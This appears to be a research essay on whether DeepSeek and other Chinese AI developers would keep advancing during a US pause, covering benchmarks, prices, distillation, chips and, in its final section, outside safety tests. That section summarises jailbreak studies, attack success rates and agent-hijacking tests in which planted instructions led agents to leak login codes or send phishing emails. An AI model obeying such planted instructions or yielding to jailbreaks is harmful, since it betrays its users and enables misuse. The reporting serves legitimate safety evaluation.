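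CAISI also has to reduce each model's abilities to a single number, using a formula that assumes a model better at one kind of task is equally better at every other kind. That is plainly false for V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

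Averaging the scores can mislead because few models take every test, and a model that has taken mostly hard ones would look worse than it is. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages ranked models badly when many results were missing and the tasks differed widely in difficulty, while item response models did better. This supports the use of item response models in general more than CAISI's version, since the data were simulated and the study focused mainly on robots and other physical systems.

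Keeping the tests hidden prevents outsiders from checking them. CAISI has promised to publish a fuller description of PortBench.

### Cheaper than what?

R1 became famous for costing 27 times less to use than o1. But by September 2025, CAISI had found an American model that performed similarly to V3.1 across 13 tests and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. OpenAI was by then selling small, cheap reasoning models, so comparing DeepSeek with o1's old price no longer made sense.

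The result changed again in 2026. CAISI looked for American models that performed about as well as V4 Pro and didn't cost far more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its price for new input was more than double GPT-5.4 mini's ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but its output price was lower ($3.48 against $4.50), and its price for text it had already processed was a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. That lower price greatly reduces the cost of running AI agents that repeatedly reread the same files.

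CAISI compared the cost only on tasks that both models solved. For work that V4 Pro can't do, its price is irrelevant.

### Gaps of 3%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found in March that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, and called the gap "effectively closed". This figure comes from a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In May, CAISI found a lag of eight months. The two results hardly conflict, since the first is based on people's preferences and the second is a length of time.

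Percentages make little sense on this scale because its zero is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would fall to 20%. The best models on voting leaderboards typically have about 1,500 points, so a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points. On the usual scale, that means the leader wins about 56% of the votes. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions that several models can answer well, and when a voter likes both answers, the vote doesn't show which model is better at finding security flaws.

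Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm, publishes a similar figure based on LiveBench, a set of problems and puzzles scored out of 100. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In September it reached 3%, with the best Chinese model scoring 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The Chinese model therefore lost about 14% more marks than the American one. Only 3 of the top 15 models were Chinese.

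The fall from 15% to 3% is real progress, though part of it would probably have happened anyway. A leader that scores 83 out of 100 has little room to extend its lead, so the gap on an older test tends to close even if the followers are no nearer to the frontier.

### Kimi K3

Until July 2026, DeepSeek was the usual example of a close rival. On 16 July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. On Arena, which ranks models by votes, K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. According to Axios, it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

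Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The blogger scaling01 (2026) examined the evidence more carefully in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot had published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or work as an agent, none covered hacking or biology, and the set included little serious mathematics.

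The size of the lag also depends on the index. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On Epoch's index, the blogger scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's later score for K3 gives the same range. More than half of Artificial Analysis' index is agent work and short programming problems, and the index doesn't account for how hard each test is, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right, and it explains how K3 could alarm investors while remaining months behind at the hardest work.

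Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest American models did so with an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed an average of 28.5.

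But K3 also completed that whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3's success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run company. Even so, a rival that is well behind can be good enough to do harm. The American models' scores may slightly overstate what customers can do with them, since the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

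### Models nobody could buy

All these comparisons use models available to the testers, and by 2026 some of the best American models were not on sale. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. According to the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an earlier Moonshot model, K2.6, roughly matched Opus 4.6 two months after Opus 4.6 was released. The post's author guessed that the true gap was about six months if Mythos was included.

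The usual measure of the lag is how long ago the leader had the capabilities its rival has now. Another is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index. If Moonshot kept to its recent pace, it would reach that score around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Based on the longer trend for Chinese developers as a group, they would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

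For a developer considering a pause, the most important figure is how long rivals would take to catch up. In July 2026 Fable 5 was about 5 points ahead of K3, and scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year. If every American developer had stopped that day, Moonshot would have drawn level in four to five months, assuming it could keep up its pace without newer American models to learn from. An American developer with a better unreleased model would have had longer. Four to five months is enough for a serious round of safety testing, but not for the multi-year pause that some people want.

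scaling01 thinks the published lags are too short for other reasons as well. American developers test their models for longer before release, which might add a month, and they can run many more copies. These points are plausible, though the estimate of a month is a guess.

### V4.1 and the end of 2026

On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, the model behind Bloomberg's 3% figure. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new family, beat V4 Pro. The company began sending V4 Pro's customers to it until the larger V4.1-Pro was ready. V4.1-Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, the highest place for a Chinese model since R1.

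The price of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash may matter more than how it ranks in ability. The model costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, about a quarter of R1's price and a sixth of V4 Pro's. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) judged from early independent tests that its advantage was performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability. DeepSeek upgraded the model on 17 October, and Osawa reported in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that the new version came closer to the frontier.

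By the end of November, opinion had shifted again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would put Chinese developers about as far behind as V4 Pro was in the spring.

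## Whether DeepSeek would keep advancing if American developers slowed down

Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier while American developers kept releasing better models. If the Americans slowed down, DeepSeek might carry on at its usual pace and overtake them. Or it might slow down too, because it would have less to copy.

On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier rises by about 14 points a year. The average Chinese lag of 7 months is therefore worth 14 × 7 ÷ 12, or about 8 points. Suppose American developers stop improving their models for a year, and DeepSeek starts 8 points behind:

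- If DeepSeek is fully independent and advances at the usual American pace, it gains 14 points and finishes about 6 ahead.
- If it advances at half that pace without American help, it gains 7 and finishes about 1 behind.
- If it can only copy, it may draw level but will never pass, however long the pause lasts.

The table shows how long DeepSeek would take to catch up with American developers. It also covers a milder slowdown, in which they continue at half their usual pace.

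| DeepSeek's pace | American developers stop | American developers go at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 points a year | 10 months | 33 months |
| 7 points a year | 14 months | never |
| Copying only | never passes | never passes |

DeepSeek has gained roughly ten points a year since R1, with its score rising from 139.7 in January 2025 to 155.2 in August 2026. The right-hand column is closer to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026. In that case, the rival's pace determines whether the leaders have about a year or as long as they like.

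### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router picks a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Google researchers had used this design for years before V3, and the French company Mistral released a well-known open model of this kind in December 2023.

DeepSeek improved the router. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others, and the chips they run on, idle. Developers usually counter this with a penalty during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek largely replaced it with a simple adjustment that raises an expert's score when it gets too few tokens and lowers the score when it gets too many.

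DeepSeek's compressed key-value cache was more original. To write each new token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones. For each of them it keeps a key, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These keys and values pile up as the text gets longer, and they take up memory that could serve other customers. DeepSeek's models keep one short list of numbers instead. If *h* is the model's internal description of a token, the model computes

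*c* = *Dh*

and stores *c*, which is much shorter than the key and value together. When it needs them, it recovers them as

*k* = *Uc* and *v* = *Wc*

Training sets the matrices *D*, *U* and *W* so that the compression loses little useful information. The model stores a small part of the key separately to keep track of the token's position. DeepSeek introduced the method with V2 in May 2024 and has kept reducing the memory its models need. According to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), a Chinese analysis for investors, V4.1-Flash needs about 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens would fit in less than a gigabyte.

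DeepSeek also simplified reinforcement learning. The standard method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard to make for a reasoning model, which may abandon its approach halfway through. DeepSeek's method needs no second model because it compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test in which the older method did considerably worse on mathematics problems with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. DeepSeek's method therefore mainly saves money and effort, which matters a lot to a company short of chips.

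Western researchers could use all of this, because DeepSeek published it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati as saying that the company "basically showed its hand" by submitting the R1 paper to peer review. In 2025, Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Nvidia used R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. How much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google borrowed is unclear, since they publish little about how they train their best models.

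If American developers slowed down, DeepSeek would keep these skills and could still build on published research, including work from OpenAI and Meta. But it would see American developers prove fewer new ideas, and knowing that an idea works helps a lot in deciding where to spend scarce computing power. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method early in 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, but released a reasoning model only after o1 had shown how well the approach could work. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so no Chinese developer had yet shown that it could find the next big idea and reach the frontier with it.

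### What DeepSeek took from American models

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, and investigated with its partner Microsoft whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In April 2025 a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around protections to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also thought some of R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled that of its own models.

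OpenAI pointed out to the committee that DeepSeek, not an American rival, was the first company to reproduce its reasoning models. That could be a sign of copying, but outsiders would have seen the same result if DeepSeek simply had a very good research team.

DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's main training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, which would explain some of the resemblance that OpenAI noticed. DeepSeek says it did not include such answers on purpose. R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples, wrote the examples that DeepSeek used to start R1's training, and human annotators and V3 tidied them up.

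The paper therefore describes a way to build R1 without using any American model's output, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek built R1 that way. R1 also learned from some of V3's later training data, which the statement about web pages and e-books doesn't cover, and outsiders can't inspect any of the data.

The accusations of 2026 were more detailed. In a February memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through other companies' services to hide where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

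Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
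| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, programming, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of tools |

DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. By comparison, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts during its training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. But DeepSeek needed only thousands of good examples to make R1's reasoning readable, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could help considerably with one stage of training, though they could hardly account for a whole model.

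The content of DeepSeek's prompts is more revealing than their number. According to Anthropic, some of them had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had admitted in the R1 paper that its method works best where a program can check the answer. For tasks such as writing, the rewards have to come from another model, and the model in training may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. A better grader would help with this problem, so if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was getting help from an American model where its own method was weakest.

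### How good is the evidence of copying?

DeepSeek probably used American models in ways their owners had forbidden. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through details attached to their requests, and that the accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. It described this evidence without publishing the records, and OpenAI published less. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for stronger chip controls. But both reported similar conduct, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that an error would embarrass the company.

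That falls short of showing that R1 owed its abilities to them. People have nevertheless repeated the claim with growing certainty. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee, as fact, that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything that would let outsiders work out how much worse R1 would have been without their models. Anthropic's figures don't show which DeepSeek model benefited, if any did.

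A rough comparison suggests that copying on a large scale isn't enough to put a developer well ahead. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, but its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, scored 146.8 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had scored 146.5 two months earlier. If access to a better model mattered most, MiniMax should have been well ahead. This is weak evidence, because MiniMax may have had fewer chips and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

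MiniMax also provided the clearest example of a company following a leader. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to that model. Had Anthropic been pausing, there would have been no new model to switch to. (The old ones would still have been on sale, so a pause wouldn't stop distillation. It would limit what a rival could gain from it.)

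Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected tests, according to a 2026 account by ASIS International, an association for security professionals. If so, a company that relies on distillation may be further behind than its scores suggest. V4 Pro's poor results on CAISI's hidden tests would be consistent with this, although a small American model showed much the same weakness.

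American developers have since made their models harder to copy, partly by hiding the models' reasoning. Huxiu reported in October 2026 that some people in the Chinese industry blamed these measures for widening the gap from 3 months, after Moonshot's K3, to 6 to 12 months. If they are right, Chinese developers depended heavily on American models. But the gap may also have widened because Washington was tightening the chip rules at about the same time and American companies had released several strong models. Huxiu also applied the wider gap only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, which is odd because copied reasoning should matter most in the later stages.

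### Where DeepSeek's chips came from

A slowdown by American developers would not reduce DeepSeek's supply of chips, which depends on Nvidia, Huawei, and the American and Chinese governments. Washington could allow or block chip sales to DeepSeek whether or not American developers slowed down.

The House committee's report in April 2025 repeated these estimates from SemiAnalysis:

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
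|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until spring 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

The committee stressed that DeepSeek was using tens of thousands of chips that the United States restricted. But five-sixths of the chips in the table were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at some point, including, as NDTV noted, the H800s that trained V3. Only the H100s clearly suggest that someone broke the rules, and DeepSeek might have rented some of those abroad, which the rules then allowed. V3's final run needed about 2,000 H800s, so it did not depend on smuggled chips.

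DeepSeek may still have received some restricted chips. American officials investigated whether it had bought them through Singapore, where prosecutors charged three people in a case that the House committee linked to exports to DeepSeek. The committee was also suspicious because Nvidia attributed a large share of its sales to Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments there by value. That mismatch proves little, since companies often handle invoices in Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. The investigation and charges are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't establish how many chips reached DeepSeek or whether DeepSeek used them for its released models.

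Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical help. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited company records that describe Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The committee concluded that Nvidia had enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier on inferior chips. Some of the efficiency that made DeepSeek famous did come with American help, though the quoted passages don't show how much of the gain came from Nvidia's engineers. Chip companies routinely help large customers, and the committee acknowledged that nothing in the public record at the time identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

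### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

DeepSeek has struggled to train models on Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that persistent technical problems had kept it from completing a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that it had gone back to training on Nvidia's. Ten months later, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference (running a finished model) but still struggling with training.

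There was some progress that month. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips handled post-training, the stage after pretraining, and adjusted all of the model's parameters. Pretraining is still the harder test for a new chip. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% of the chip time used for both, though companies now spend much more on post-training.

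Reports about whether DeepSeek will train on Huawei chips changed between September and November 2026. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) said that the company would use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference and had no plans to train on them. But The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. By November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited industry sources who said that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, put full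 training in 2027.

The plan may work, but Huxiu gives good reasons to expect delays. A 950DT has about 22% of the computing speed of Nvidia's B200, so DeepSeek would need to connect a great many of them. In tests of DeepSeek's communication software, each chip gathered results from the experts 20% more slowly when the work was spread over 128 chips instead of 8.

Breakdowns also become more common in a larger cluster. Huawei's figure is one failure every 300 hours for 1,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 16,000 would have one every

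300 × 1,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 19 hours

or about 70 during a run as long as V3's. Nvidia's customers face the same problem, but they have had years to build tools for isolating a broken chip and resuming work.

Supply is another limit. Huxiu cites industry research suggesting that DeepSeek's order would take up about 40% of a year's production of the 950DT, and expects full delivery to take until 2028. Other Chinese developers still rely on American hardware for pretraining. According to Huxiu, Moonshot did about 70% of its most advanced pretraining on Nvidia chips rented abroad, the kind of access Washington restricted in November 2026.

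Training on Chinese chips is still possible. Meituan has already trained a competitive model on them, and Huawei has trained its own 718-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek is also trying to make the switch easier. It has adapted much of its low-level software to Ascend and published the results, and The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported that DeepSeek was helping Huawei design future chips. Dependence on Nvidia looks like a serious problem for 2027 and perhaps a much smaller one by 2030.

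### How fast would DeepSeek go alone?

DeepSeek seems to do more than follow American developers. It has made real improvements to how models store text and how they learn to reason, and it has the engineers and money to make more. But it doesn't seem fully independent, because its models have pursued approaches that American developers found first, and it probably used American models in training.

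DeepSeek would most likely fall between these cases, advancing at about half the American pace or a little more. Its 10 points a year is a reasonable guess at the upper end, since it reached that pace with American models to learn from. At 7 to 10 points a year, DeepSeek would finish a one-year American pause between 1 point behind and 2 points ahead. That is effectively a tie, because Epoch's 90% range for V4 Pro is nearly 4 points wide.

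Moonshot would be a more pressing worry than DeepSeek. Its K3 was about 5 points behind the American frontier in July 2026. If Moonshot advanced at half the American pace, it would need about nine months to catch up, roughly twice as long as at its own recent pace. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot also had over 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, so it may have depended more on Claude.

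These estimates could easily be wrong, because past lags would look the same for a follower and an independent rival. A company that copies every American advance seven months late will stay seven months behind, and so will one that started seven months late, copies nothing and works at the same speed. The two would behave differently only if the leaders stopped, which they haven't. DeepSeek fell further behind after R1, but either a shortage of chips or a shortage of things to copy could explain that.

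DeepSeek's pace would probably also change during a pause. It could move quickly at first while it caught up with existing methods and models, then slow down near the frontier, where it would have to find new ideas itself. Investors and the Chinese government might put in far more money if they saw a chance to take the lead, or feel less need to hurry if the Americans were no longer pulling away.

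V5 will test part of this. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips and the model comes close to the frontier, the US government will have lost much of its power to slow the company down. But DeepSeek will have had American models to learn from while training V5, so nobody will know how well the company would have done without them.

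## How DeepSeek's safeguards performed in outside tests

DeepSeek's pace should worry a cautious leader only if DeepSeek would be less careful with what it built. Outsiders can't watch the company make decisions, but they can test its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers usually send a model a list of such requests and count how many it answers. They often add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The share it answers under attack is called the attack success rate, and a high rate indicates weak safeguards.

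### Fifty out of fifty

On 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco, the American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known of these tests. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each one. It succeeded against R1 all 50 times, and the assessment cost less than $50.

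The same program succeeded 26% of the time against o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it succeeded 86% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 96% against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1.

Fifty requests is a small sample, though a perfect score is still informative. If the program's true success rate against R1 is *p*, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*⁵⁰. This falls below 5% when

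*p* < 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

so the test supports a true rate above about 94%, with 95% confidence. That applies to this program and this list of requests, and other attacks have done better or worse.

The test can't distinguish R1 from Llama. If the program's true success rate against both models were 98%, it would still score 50 out of 50 against R1 about 36% of the time. But the gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

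Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. They did not test this, and Llama's score counts against it, because Meta had spent far more on training and got nearly the same result. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into making R1 refuse harmful requests. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since its post recommends that companies buy third-party protection, which Cisco sells.

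An attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Cisco counted an attack on a request as successful if its program found any jailbreak that worked. If a model resists each attempt 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Against a model that resists 99% of the time, the probability is 18%. With one attempt, the two models would look almost equally safe (10% and 1%), and with several hundred they would look equally unsafe. Rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, and only the gaps between models within one test mean much.

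### The US government's tests

CAISI tested newer models in September 2025. According to NIST, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models.

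This gap is much wider than in most academic studies, probably because the jailbreak was common. American developers had had time to train their models against it. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek had not kept up with known attacks, but it doesn't show that the American models would resist a new one. *X-Teaming* (2025) introduced a stronger attack that succeeded 98.1% of the time against DeepSeek's V3 and 96.2% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model.

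CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so its tests did not include any filters that DeepSeek puts around its own chatbot. GPT-5 and Opus 4, by contrast, are available only through services whose owners can add filters. This makes the comparison a fair test of what people get when they download DeepSeek's models, but a less fair test of how well each company trains a model to refuse.

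CAISI also tested AI agents for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, websites or files that an agent reads while working for a user. A hijacked agent may send the attacker private data or download and run malicious code. In CAISI's tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow the planted instructions.

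The ratio of 12 doesn't measure how often the attacks worked. Ticong reports that R1 tried to give away a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails (fraudulent messages meant to steal information) in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The planted instructions therefore failed more often than they worked in these two tests, even against DeepSeek, but a business would still be unwise to give such an agent access to its email.

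Hijacking also differs from answering a harmful request because it harms the person using the agent. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix it, whether or not they care about catastrophic risks.

### Censorship

CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models itself, so the bias must come from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

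Refusing to discuss a subject is a separate problem from repeating a false claim about it. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

These results support Thierer's worry that censorship would spread along with Chinese software. They have little to do with whether DeepSeek would cause an accident or help a terrorist. The figures come from ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the censorship would hold up under a jailbreak. Without that evidence, it doesn't follow that a company able to keep its models off the subject of Tiananmen could also have kept them off the subject of nerve agents.

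### A critic of the government's report

Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" models that rarely refuse anything, called CAISI's report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that CAISI used private tests that nobody else could repeat and never looked for American bias in American models. He also argued that CAISI should have included open models such as Llama and Mistral's, and that doing so would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards.

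His point about open models is good, but he overlooked that gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which was one of the four American models CAISI tested, is also open. Its score would help settle the argument, but NIST's summary gives only one combined figure for the American models. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, an open American model resisted a common jailbreak about as well as closed ones did, and openness can't explain DeepSeek's 94%. Hartford says the larger version of gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures.

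CAISI said in the report that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Lutnick included no similar caveat in his statement about American dominance.

### V4 Pro in 2026

DeepSeek's models later became much better at refusing direct requests. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety group in California, sent V4 Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused all of the direct requests.

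Under attack it refused almost nothing. They tried three jailbreaks, and the success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every subject.

| Attack | Effort | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Another new jailbreak | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media as a way to attack V3.2, the previous model, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained V4 Pro to resist it. DeepSeek either didn't try or didn't succeed. This is stronger evidence of neglect than Cisco's result, because DeepSeek was new to this kind of scrutiny in January 2025, but by April 2026 it had received more than a year of bad publicity about jailbreaks.

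Struppek and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have added filters. If it did, they failed.

Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers vague or wrong, so a high success rate can overstate the danger. But V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming when jailbroken. The study has no comparison models, so it can't show how V4 Pro compares with models such as Llama or GPT-5.5 under the same attacks.

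### Chinese models or open models?

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful early comparison. Researchers from two University of California campuses and Cisco's research arm tested R1 and V3 alongside Meta's open Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's closed o3-mini. They first sent harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows how often each model responded safely.

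| Test | R1 | V3 | Llama 3.3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of prohibited subjects | 52% | 39% | 53% | 70% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7% | 15% | 27% | 81% |
| Misuse of a tool for running code | 50% | 82% | 70% | 95% |
| Phishing conversations | 0% | 0% | 4% | 95% |

On the broadest test, R1 did as well as Llama. It did worse than Llama on the three tests about computer crime, though on cyberattacks and phishing the two were much closer to each other than to o3-mini. In the phishing test, each model was asked to trick another AI model playing the victim, and only o3-mini usually declined.

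Zhou and colleagues also sent 250 harmless requests that looked suspicious. R1 fully answered 96% of them, while OpenAI's more cautious o3-mini fully answered 93%.

Jailbreaks succeeded 74% of the time against R1, 85% against V3, 82% against Llama 3.3 and 57% against o3-mini, so R1 was the most resistant of the original open models. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark published 15 months later, found much the same pattern. Its strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time against DeepSeek's V3.2 and between 71% and 99% of the time against open models from Meta and Mistral.

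| Test | DeepSeek | Western open model | Western closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1: 100% | Llama 3.1: 96% | o1-preview: 26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1: 74% | Llama 3.3: 82% | o3-mini: 57% |
| *X-Teaming* | V3: 98% | Llama 3, with extra safety training: 92% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 96% |
| *MT-JailBench* | V3.2: 82% | Llama 4 Scout: 90% | GPT-5: 39% |

In each row, DeepSeek's model is within 8 points of the Western open model, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Its gap with the closed model ranges from 2 to 74 points. On this evidence, DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks was ordinary for a developer of open models. R1's weak safeguards therefore gave American companies only slightly more reason to fear slowing down than Meta's did.

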